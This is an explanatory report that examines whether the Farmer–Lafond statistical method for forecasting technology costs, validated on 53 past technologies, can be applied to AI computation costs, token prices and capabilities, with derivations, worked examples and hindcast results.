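# Can Forecasting Methods Tested on Past Technologies Predict the Cost and Capability of AI?

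## The forecasting method and the question about AI

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will cost, how well it will perform or how widely people will use it at some future date. Forecasters have mostly relied on expert opinion, but they can also fit a simple statistical model to past prices and use it to project future ones. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out one such model and tested it on the price histories of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. J. Doyne Farmer is a complexity scientist at the University of Oxford, and François Lafond is his colleague at its Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). It is not yet known whether their model also works for artificial intelligence, and the answer depends largely on how we define progress in AI.

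### From Moore's law to a general pattern

The idea began with computer chips. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, described exponential growth in the number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a chip. Moore's law usually refers to a doubling of this number every two years, or growth of about 40% a year. Smaller transistors also switch faster, use less power and cost less per calculation, so people soon used "Moore's law" for all of these trends. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, Farmer said that computers had become roughly a billion times faster since 1965, but that this trend was now coming to an end.

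Hard drives improved in a similar way, although the physics of magnetic storage has little to do with the density of transistors. Researchers then found exponential improvement, usually much slower, in industrial chemicals, energy equipment and household goods. The generalised Moore's law is the claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, at a rate particular to that technology. Unit cost is the cost of a fixed amount of something, such as a kilogram of polystyrene or a watt of solar generating capacity.

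How far the rates can differ is clear from three ways of making electricity that Farmer and Lafond compare. Coal has no trend. Its inflation-adjusted price moved up and down by a factor of three or so over 150 years, and at the time of their study coal cost about what it had in 1890. Nuclear power became dearer: the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States, though very variable, went on to rise by a factor of two or three. Solar cells found their first practical use at almost the same moment, on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, which is about $1,910 in 2013 money, and by 2013 it cost 82 cents. That is a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Since 1980 the average rate has been about 10% a year. (These figures are for the solar module alone. The rest of an installation has not cheapened as fast.)

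Nobody has fully explained why the cost of solar power fell while the cost of nuclear power, a technology of the same age, rose. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Farmer offered a partial explanation: products that a factory can more or less print, as it does chips, tend to improve quickly, while products with many interdependent parts improve slowly because engineers have to change several parts at once. Stricter safety requirements account for some of the rise in nuclear costs, but he thinks their effect is too small to explain the gap with solar. If no theory can predict how fast a new technology will improve, a forecaster has to estimate the rate from that technology's own record, and the record for modern AI services is only a few years long.

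The "law" is also less general than the word suggests. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn were among the 13 they excluded. Farmer said in the interview that most technologies do not show the pattern. The share in their data is much higher, but they took the data mainly from whatever price series the literature offered, which is not a random sample of technologies. Even for computers, a constant rate of improvement is an approximation. Studies over very long spans have found improvement faster than exponential, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be reasonable only over periods of fifty years or less.

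Where the pattern holds, it is useful because the forecaster doesn't need to know which inventions are coming. Farmer recalled a chip designer who objected, at a meeting, to the idea that Moore's law guaranteed anything. The designer said that they had repeatedly felt stuck, with no idea how to reach the next step, until somebody thought of something. The overall rate of progress was fairly steady even though the individual breakthroughs were unpredictable. Solar prices fell less evenly. Material shortages held them on a plateau for much of the 2000s, and they plunged after Chinese manufacturers entered the market. A forecast from the trend would have missed both events but still got the long-run direction right. Such a forecast therefore needs a range around it, and most of Farmer and Lafond's work went into calculating how wide that range should be.

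### Rates of change in logarithms

When a cost falls by a constant percentage every year, it is multiplied by the same factor each year. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the natural logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount each year and plots as a straight line over time. The drift, written μ, is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative when cost falls.

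For slow changes the drift is almost the same number as the percentage. For fast ones the two part company:

| Change in cost over a year | Multiplier | Percentage fall | Change in natural log | Time for cost to halve | What $100 becomes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fall | 0.90 | 10% | −0.105 | 6.6 years | $72.90 |
| Halving | 0.50 | 50% | −0.693 | 12 months | $12.50 |
| Fivefold fall | 0.20 | 80% | −1.609 | 5.2 months | $0.80 |
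| Thirteenfold fall | 0.077 | 92.3% | −2.565 | 3.2 months | $0.05 |

Percentages close to 100 make very different rates of decline look similar. After three years, a $100 price falls to 80 cents if it drops 80% a year, and to 5 cents if it drops 92% a year. A price that fell thirteenfold each year would take about three years to fall by as large a factor as the price of solar modules did between 1956 and 2013.

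Logarithms also avoid a common confusion between rates of increase and rates of decrease. If the number of transistors on a chip grows by 41% a year and the chip's price stays the same, the cost of one transistor falls by 29% a year. These figures describe the same change, and in logarithms they are 0.35 and −0.35. Farmer and Lafond estimate a faster fall in transistor costs, with a drift of −0.50, or 39% a year. Their estimate is −0.10 for photovoltaics and −0.02 for American milk. DNA sequencing fell fastest, with a drift of −0.84, or 57% a year. No technology in the collection had a fivefold fall in cost per year, even on average over a short record.

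### Four things that "AI progress" can mean

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, programs that use billions of adjustable numbers to produce text and computer code. Training sets those numbers by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests. Developers pay for training before a model goes on sale and for inference every time somebody uses it. They usually charge customers by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with rules for scoring the answers.

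With these terms in hand, one can separate four quantities that often go under the single name of AI progress.

Computation per dollar is the measure closest to Moore's original subject. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform, and its inverse, dollars per operation, is a unit cost. The unit is well defined but incomplete, because a chip that calculates quickly but waits a long time for data is worth less than its arithmetic speed implies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, has introduced an index that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

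Price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any AI model reaches a given benchmark score. Token prices alone aren't directly comparable, because a token from a weak model and a token from a strong one are different goods. Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with television sets, which improved so much over the decades that the price of "a television" is a poor unit. They call the search for units that stay constant a ubiquitous problem in the field. Fixing the benchmark score is meant to hold quality constant, but it does so only to the extent that the score captures what buyers care about.

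Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from better training methods, data and model designs, and it would lower costs even if chips never improved again. For that reason, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes used in a forecast of when AI will reach very high levels of ability, treats this software progress separately from growth in computing power. Software progress is measured in computation, so finding the cost in dollars requires multiplying the computation needed by its price.

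Multiplication links the first three quantities. The price of an answer from an AI model is roughly the number of operations it takes, times the cost per operation, times the seller's markup. Suppose that in a year operations become 30% cheaper and a given quality of answer comes to need half as many of them. If the markup doesn't change, the price falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of its old level. In natural logarithms, the two changes add: −0.357 + (−0.693) = −1.050. However, estimates of algorithmic progress often concern training, while customers pay for inference. Halving the computation for training doesn't lower the cost of inference unless the finished model also takes less computation to run. The markup can also change independently, since a company may sell below cost to win customers or raise its prices once it has them.

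Frontier capability is the performance of the best model available at a given date, whatever it costs to train or run. Most public argument about AI concerns this quantity, which is not measured in dollars. The size of the world's largest solar farm can grow because modules have become cheaper or because someone spent more, and an observer cannot tell which from its size alone. Likewise, the best AI model improves partly because computation gets cheaper and algorithms get better, and partly because developers spend more on it.

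Researchers do not even agree on the shape of the growth in frontier AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to one well-known series and placed its steepest point in June 2025. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* likens that reading to the official forecasts that kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off.

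Farmer and Lafond built their method for unit cost because they had data on it and it is comparable across technologies. The same equations can be applied to benchmark scores, but the case for trusting the method rests on thousands of trial forecasts of past costs, which don't show how far forecasts of benchmark scores tend to miss. Computation per dollar and price at fixed performance are both measures of cost. Algorithmic progress is like a cost measured in computation instead of money. Frontier capability is the furthest from what the method was built to forecast, and there the method offers at most a simple baseline for judging forecasts made in other ways.

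### Why the question is live

The group that built the method has now taken up AI. Farmer leads the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, which he presented in the Oxford Martin School video *Which technologies will shape our future?* (2026). According to the school, the programme will concentrate on the energy transition, where the method has mostly been applied, and on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. The researchers plan to publish their data through Our World in Data, a public statistics site.

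The programme's results so far concern diffusion. The one recent publication that INET Oxford lists for it is an August 2026 working paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. In it, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-shaped growth curves were very similar. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread were typically right to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The abstract lists AI among the transitions for which such forecasts are vital, but the forecasts it reports are for solar and wind power. Adoption also differs from cost and capability, since a tool can spread quickly at a constant price or become much cheaper while few people use it.

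Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews the group's decade of work on performance curves, the records of cost or performance over time that the method uses, and closes with a research agenda. He revised the paper in December 2025, and the Santa Fe Institute's press published it in February 2026 as a chapter in a two-volume collection. The abstract does not mention AI. The works on AI in his reference list are the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, a survey of thousands of AI researchers about their field's future, and two papers on language models as forecasters. None of the titles in the list describes a study of what AI costs.

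The survey uses the older method of asking experts, and Farmer and Lafond have reservations about it. They point out that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They attribute such errors to shared information, herding and vested interest, any of which could affect people who build AI systems for a living. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside statistical forecasts.

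## The statistical model and the conditions it needs

If a technology's cost fell by exactly the same percentage every year, two past prices would be enough to forecast it indefinitely. Real costs stray from any such path, so a forecast needs a range. The width of that range depends on how far costs stray and whether they later return to the path.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Write y(t) for the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The traditional way to fit Moore's law is regression, which means drawing the straight line through the logarithms that makes the squared misses as small as possible:

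y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The slope μ is the drift, and e(t) is year t's deviation from the line. Each deviation is independent of the one before. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20% more expensive than the line implies, the expected cost for the following year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead, in which each year's log cost equals last year's plus the drift plus a random shock:

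y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks n(t) come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation K, which is the technology's volatility. Applying the rule year after year from a starting value y(0) gives:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

The first two terms are the same as in the regression, but every past shock is still in the sum. After the shortage, the forecaster expects the cost to fall at its usual rate from the new level, so the whole future path is 20% higher than it would have been.

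Neither description is obviously right for technology. Prices come back down when a shortage ends, but an invention that makes production cheaper has a lasting effect. Econometricians can test whether shocks last, but the tests need long records, and Farmer and Lafond judged most of their own records too short. They chose the random walk because on average it forecast better, especially over short horizons. Outside technology, *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared forecasts on fourteen annual series of US data, and the model with lasting shocks was regularly the better one there too.

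The choice matters most for the range around the forecast. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) simulated series of 100 periods that grew by 2.5% a period. They fitted a trend line, which assumes that shocks don't accumulate, to a set of series in which shocks did. The usual formula gave a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate. The estimates actually varied by about 0.51 points, twelve times as much, so a forecaster who made this mistake would be far too confident.

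Conversely, when the simulated series always returned to its trend line, the random-walk model overstated the uncertainty about growth roughly tenfold. Clements and Hendry also tried both models on British national income from 1870 to 1993. The trend line's forecast ranges were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk was more accurate 25 and 50 years ahead, and the trend line was more accurate 75 and 100 years ahead. So the random walk is the more cautious choice and probably the better one for forecasts of a decade or two, though it won't fit every series.

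### Where the forecast error comes from

A forecaster in year t has m past yearly changes in log cost, which takes m + 1 years of prices. The estimated drift, written μ̂, is the average of those changes. When one adds them up, all the prices in the middle cancel:

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

Only the first and last prices affect the estimate. The forecast for τ years ahead then extends the estimated drift from the latest price:

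ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ

An odd final price therefore does damage twice, because it shifts both the starting point and the slope.

Converting the forecast from a logarithm back into money gives the median cost, which the actual cost is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The mean would be higher because a few expensive outcomes pull it up. Farmer and Lafond prefer the median partly because they can calculate it without knowing the volatility.

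Subtracting the forecast from what actually happens leaves two pieces:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + n(t+2) + … + n(t+τ)]

The first part of the forecast error comes from misestimating the drift, and it adds up every year. If the true drift is −0.10 and the estimate is −0.12, the forecast is off by 0.02 after one year and 0.20 after ten. The second part is the sum of the new shocks, which nobody could have known in advance.

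How large is the error likely to be? The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent shocks is the sum of their variances, so τ years of new shocks contribute τK². The average of m past shocks has variance K²/m. Multiplying that average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the misestimated drift contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, and the two contributions add:

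variance of the error = K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The contributions are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope contributes more. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when forecasters have to estimate the parameters, the forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon for a trend line as well as for a random walk.

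### Putting every technology on one scale

If the forecaster knew K, dividing the error by K√A would give a number with a standard normal distribution, whatever the technology. In practice K also has to come from the same m changes, and a short record can look calm by luck. The Student t distribution allows for this. It resembles the normal distribution but gives more probability to extreme values, and the difference grows as the number of "degrees of freedom" shrinks. Here that number is m − 1, because the forecaster has already used up one piece of information in estimating the drift. With K̂ for the estimated volatility, the result is:

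error / (K̂√A) follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom

The distribution on the right does not depend on the drift, the volatility or the horizon, so very different kinds of forecast errors can be compared. Suppose a forecast made one year ahead from five past changes misses by 0.10 in log cost, or about 10%. The rescaled error is about 4.6 for American milk, which has a volatility of 0.02, and about 0.4 for transistors, which have a volatility of 0.24. The miss is a bad failure for milk but unremarkable for transistors.

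Many of Farmer and Lafond's series contain only 15 or 20 yearly values, far too few to test whether a 95% range for a single technology contains 95% of outcomes. After rescaling, all forecasts with the same m should follow one curve, so Farmer and Lafond could pool 53 technologies to check the formula. Pooling assumes that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in drift and volatility, which Farmer and Lafond call a bold assumption.

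The derivation so far also treats each year's shock as unrelated to the last. In the data, a disappointing year tends to precede another one. Part of this may come from the way people record prices, since many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates correlation between neighbouring changes. To allow for it, Farmer and Lafond make each shock the sum of a fresh disturbance and a fraction θ of the previous year's disturbance. They leave the central forecast alone and enlarge A. For long records and distant horizons, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a handy approximation for the enlarged value:

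A × (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond use θ = 0.63 for every technology, which makes A about 1.9 times as large and the range about 38% wider in logarithms. They chose this value because it reproduces the size of the errors in their hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date, using only the data available then. The average of the values estimated from individual technologies is only about 0.25. They put little trust in those individual values because θ is hard to estimate from short series, but the gap remains unresolved.

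### A worked example: transistors

Farmer and Lafond's transistor record has 38 yearly prices, which give 37 year-to-year changes. The drift is −0.50 and the volatility is 0.24. The table shows the calculation for a forecast five years beyond the end of the record, without the correction for correlated shocks.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change in log cost | −0.50 × 5 | −2.50 |
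| Median cost as a share of the starting cost | e^−2.50 | 0.082, a 12-fold fall |
| A | 5 + 5²/37 | 5.68 |
| Typical size of the error, K√A | 0.24 × √5.68 | 0.572 |
| Student t multiplier for a 95% range, 36 degrees of freedom | read from a table | 2.028 |
| Half-width of the range | 2.028 × 0.572 | 1.16 |
| Range for the change in log cost | −2.50 ± 1.16 | −3.66 to −1.34 |
| Range for the fall in cost | e^1.34 to e^3.66 | 3.8-fold to 39-fold |

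A batch of transistors that costs $100 at the start would have a median cost of about $8 five years later, with a 95% range from $2.60 to $26. Most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks, which account for 5 of the 5.68 in A. Error in the estimated drift accounts for the remaining 0.68. With θ at 0.63, the full version of the correction keeps the same median but widens the range to between about $1.80 (a 56-fold fall) and about $37 (a 2.7-fold fall).

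### The five conditions

These formulas will produce a range from any list of prices, but whether that range is meaningful depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Where the derivation uses it | What a violation does |
|---|---|---|
| Constant unit: the price is for the same thing every year | The yearly changes that give μ̂ and K̂ | Biases the forecast |
| Steady drift: costs go on falling at the past average rate | The extension of μ̂ over τ years | Biases the forecast, or makes the range too narrow if the drift keeps wandering |
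| Regular shocks: normal, of constant typical size, and independent or linked only through θ | The addition of variances and the Student t distribution | Usually makes the range too narrow |
| Enough history: several yearly changes | The τ²/m term and the m − 1 degrees of freedom | Makes the range uselessly wide, or leaves none at all |
| Membership of the tested population: the technology behaves like those in the hindcasts | The pooling of errors and the borrowed value of θ | Leaves a range with no evidence that it is valid |

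A constant unit is hard to find. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is about as well defined as a unit can be, but Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised its price, so a modern kilowatt-hour from coal is a somewhat different product from an old one. When the price record doesn't account for improvements in quality, the measured price falls too slowly and the forecast for a fixed quality is too high. A one-time change in the unit can also distort the forecast. If a statistician switches to a new measure that halves the recorded price, the log price drops by 0.69 in one year. In a record of four annual changes, that lowers the estimated drift by 0.17, and the forecaster then projects this error into every future year. The switch also inflates the estimated volatility, so the forecast range is wider and centred on the wrong value.

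The assumption of steady drift can fail even when every part of a technology behaves regularly. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) split the cost of wind power into components, though they still use the Farmer–Lafond formula to set their forecast ranges. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980. Other investment costs, including installation and permits, have not fallen on average in almost three decades, possibly because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, that total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35.

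The bias can become large. If half of a $100 cost falls by 4% a year while the other half stays fixed, the total falls by 2% in the first year. A forecaster who extended that rate would predict a cost of $36 after fifty years, when the true figure would be $56.

This happens because the components add. When components multiply, their constant drifts sum to another constant drift. The price of an AI answer is partly a product, but one of its factors, the cost per operation, is itself a sum that includes chips, buildings and electricity. Another factor, the seller's markup, can't shrink forever. Lafond and colleagues warn that prices and costs often move at different rates when sellers consider expected learning in setting prices, and many of the field's records are prices.

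Production growth can also change the drift. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows steadily, this gives the same forecasts as a steady fall over time. Lafond and colleagues write the drift as μ = ωr, where ω is the change in log cost per unit of change in log cumulative production and r is the yearly growth of log cumulative production. For transistors, ω is −0.849 and r is 0.582, which gives a drift of −0.494, almost exactly the value they measured directly. If production really causes the cost reductions, halving its growth would halve the drift. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs fall as a function of time, but $12 to $15 if they fall as a function of cumulative production and deployment slows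 in plausible ways.

Clements and Hendry regard sudden changes of this sort (structural breaks) as a likely main cause of failed econometric forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several, so their hindcast errors already reflect some breaks of ordinary size. A drift that keeps wandering is worse, because squared errors can grow faster than the square of the horizon, making the formula's range increasingly too narrow with each year ahead.

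The regular-shocks condition is the most forgiving of the conditions where extreme values are concerned. Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks with far more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, and found that these raised errors mainly at short horizons, because many shocks average out over longer periods. Correlation between shocks matters more, as the size of the θ correction indicates. Prices that move in steps also cause problems. If a seller leaves a list price unchanged for three years, the estimated drift and volatility are both zero, so the formula gives a range of zero width just before what may be a large cut.

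Compared with these, the effect of a short history is easy to measure. The table below repeats the five-year transistor forecast with the same drift and volatility, as if they had been estimated from fewer yearly changes. The multipliers for the two shortest records come from MedCalc's *Student's t-Distribution (t-table)*.

| Yearly changes, m | A | Student t multiplier | 95% range after five years |
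|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 5.68 | 2.028 | 3.8-fold to 39-fold fall |
| 5 | 10.00 | 2.776 | 1.5-fold to 100-fold fall |
| 4 | 11.25 | 3.182 | 6% rise to 158-fold fall |
| 3 | 13.33 | 4.303 | 3.6-fold rise to 530-fold fall |

With three changes on record, the forecaster cannot be confident that the cost will fall, despite an estimated drift of 39% a year. The Student t distribution then has infinite variance, so the expected squared error is also infinite. Farmer and Lafond did not test records shorter than four changes. With only one change, the forecaster cannot estimate volatility and so cannot give a range.

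Monthly prices give many more observations of the shocks than annual prices, which improves the estimate of volatility if the monthly shocks are independent. But the estimate of yearly drift is no more precise with three years of monthly prices than with three years of annual prices, because it depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them.

The new technology must also belong to the population on which the method was tested, and algebra can't establish that. A short record can't show whether the technology's shocks last, whether they are normally distributed or how they are correlated, so the forecaster borrows those properties from other technologies and has to argue that the new one resembles them. The 53 technologies are not a random sample, because Farmer and Lafond chose them for their falling costs, and this makes the resemblance harder to argue. Someone who picks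 a new technology because its price has just collapsed is selecting on the same feature with much less data, so part of the steep drift is likely to be luck.

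## How the method performed on past technologies

A forecaster who borrows an error range from other technologies needs to know which technologies it came from and how far off their forecasts were. Hindcasts provide that information, but there is little agreement on which forecasting rule to test. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolate technological trends, kept 25 of 5,498 results, and noted that no method was generally accepted as the best.

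### Six laws on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six competing laws, each of which makes cost depend on something different. They describe the comparison as the first to be statistically rigorous. They collected inflation-adjusted unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, in unbroken annual records of 10 to 39 years.

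| Law | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier | About as well as Wright |
| Moore (generalised) | Time | Close behind, somewhat worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production (economies of scale) | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
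| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

For every possible starting year, the test fitted a regression to the earlier data and forecast the later years. The error was the size of the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual values. The square root of that error grew by roughly 0.025 for each additional year forecast, with little difference between the laws.

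Differences in forecast accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Forecasts for beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium, for example, were much better than average. Computer hardware improved much faster than chemicals or beer, but along the same kind of curve.

The Nordhaus law combines the two best single predictors, time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The two predictors rise together so closely that a regression has almost no basis for separating their effects, so small random variations in the data can greatly change the estimate of each.

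### Why time and experience are hard to separate

Sahal's 1979 argument explains why Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well. Suppose that log cost changes by μ every year and log cumulative production grows by r every year. Log cost then changes by μ/r for each unit increase in log cumulative production, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope μ/r. This line is Wright's law, and it would appear even if production did not cause costs to fall. Nagy and colleagues estimated μ, r and the slope separately for each of their technologies, and the slopes clustered tightly around μ/r.

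The argument depends on cumulative production growing smoothly, which it can do even though factory output often fluctuates, because one bad year hardly changes a running total. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for how much smoother the total is. If annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production varies only about 22% as much as the growth of annual production. An industry with large swings in output can therefore still have an experience curve that looks like a time trend.

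They then repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using a random-walk version of both laws. They excluded DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it. They gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years they were forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

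The reduction in cost with each doubling of cumulative production also varied widely between technologies. Estimates by Lafond and colleagues imply reductions of about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 44% for transistors. Early studies of experience curves suggested a standard figure of 20%, but Lafond and colleagues think this was almost surely a result of biased samples.

Other researchers have reached stronger but conflicting conclusions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 test by Alberth, who forecast one to six doublings of production ahead and found the experience curve vastly better than a time trend. They also cite 2016 work by Magee and co-authors on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially, which favours the time trend.

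Higher production can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Separating the two effects requires a period when production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used American military production in the Second World War, when the war largely determined demand. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to a trend over time.

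If that split holds more widely, a forecast from time alone will be too optimistic when production slows and too pessimistic when it speeds up, but the error would be about half as large as Wright's law implies. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before will get nearly the same forecast from either law, and Moore's law is easier to use because it doesn't require a production forecast.

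### How well the error ranges held up

Nagy and colleagues established that trends have some predictive value. Farmer and Lafond tested whether outcomes fall within a forecast's stated range as often as they should. For each of 53 technologies, they took six consecutive yearly prices, which give five yearly changes, and forecast the price in every later year on record. They then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. They chose such a short history to get as many forecasts as possible.

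Many of the thousands of forecasts overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. A forecast from 1960 to 1970 and one from 1961 to 1971 share most of the same shocks, so if one misses badly, the other probably will too. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial copies of the whole data set, with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities. They ran the same forecasts on each copy and checked whether the real errors fell within the spread of the simulated ones.

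The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate that the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been if each year's shock were independent of the last. Setting θ, the correction for correlated shocks, to 0.63 removes this difference. With that value, the simulated errors matched the real ones well for forecasts of three to 20 years. For forecasts of one and two years, the real errors were larger than the simulated ones, though still just within the plausible range. With θ at 0.25, roughly the average of the values estimated from individual technologies, the predicted errors were too small for forecasts of one to six years.

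The shape of the error distribution gave a similar result. The rescaled errors should follow the Student t distribution, and Farmer and Lafond used three measures of how far they deviated from it. With θ at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the simulated collections deviated more than the real data did, so the real data's deviation could easily be chance. With θ at 0.25, only 0.1% to 1.1% deviated more.

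This is good agreement, but Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the sizes match, and they had no second collection on which to test it. However, they adjusted only this one number, and no single value was guaranteed to fit all 20 horizons at once. Lafond and colleagues later forecast solar prices with the same Moore's law model but used θ = 0.23, the average across technologies. That value widens a long-range forecast by about 20% in logarithms, compared with 38% for 0.63. For a forecaster who wants ranges that match the hindcast errors, 0.63 is the better choice.

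Farmer and Lafond also looked at whether each technology's drift is steady. When they lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if drift were constant. If drift had varied a lot, older data would have been less relevant and longer windows would have helped less. Results were similar for windows of up to 35 changes, but only five technologies have records that long. At longer forecast horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference was small enough to be chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, but it came from far fewer technologies.

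As a last check, they repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of the technologies. The pattern of error growth stayed the same, so no small group of technologies produces the result by itself. This check can't reveal a bias that affects the entire collection.

### What the collection contains

Farmer and Lafond call their data motley. They took most of the series from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals, a group that here includes metals such as aluminium. Only five of those 39 have 20 or more yearly prices. Many of the chemical series come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they stop before the 1973 oil embargo, which would have been a hard test for forecasts of petrochemical costs.

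Long records also count for much more than short ones, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of the record's length. American milk, with 79 yearly values, accounts for about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, or a fifth of the total. According to Lafond and colleagues, the milk series records a measure of performance rather than a cost. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference.

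For AI, the more serious limitation is that most of these technologies' costs fell slowly. Forty-eight of the 53 technologies have drifts between −0.01 and −0.12, which is a fall of at most about 11% a year. The other five improved much faster. The table lists them, with photovoltaics and milk for comparison. The number of hindcasts for each technology is determined by the length of its record.

| Technology | Drift μ | Fall per year | Volatility K | K from linear fit | K from log-log fit | Hindcasts up to 20 years ahead |
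|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 28 |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 105 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 450 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | −0.45 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 430 |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 28 |
| Photovoltaics | −0.10 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 370 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1,270 |

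The five fast technologies account for about 16% of the forecasts, and most of those are for transistors and memory chips. Only DNA sequencing fell in cost faster than hard disks did, at a rate of about 2.3-fold a year. Its 13 yearly prices allow 28 overlapping forecasts, none more than seven years ahead. No hindcasts cover technologies whose prices fall even faster, as some AI prices do.

Volatility rises with speed. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 pairs of values:

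K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

Since μ is negative, a faster decline goes with a larger K. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. A fit in logarithms accounts for 73%:

K = e^−0.68 × (−μ)^0.72

They had no theoretical reason to expect such a link, but they suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Whatever the cause, the link is a useful check on a short record. If three or four years of prices show a technology halving in cost every year with almost no variation, the low variation is probably luck, since the linear fit would put its K at about 0.55.

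The two fits agree for slow technologies but diverge for fast ones, where both are rough guides. Only five points lie beyond −0.12, so the slope of the straight line depends heavily on them, and DNA sequencing was more volatile than either fit implies.

### Selection, broken trends and imperfect units

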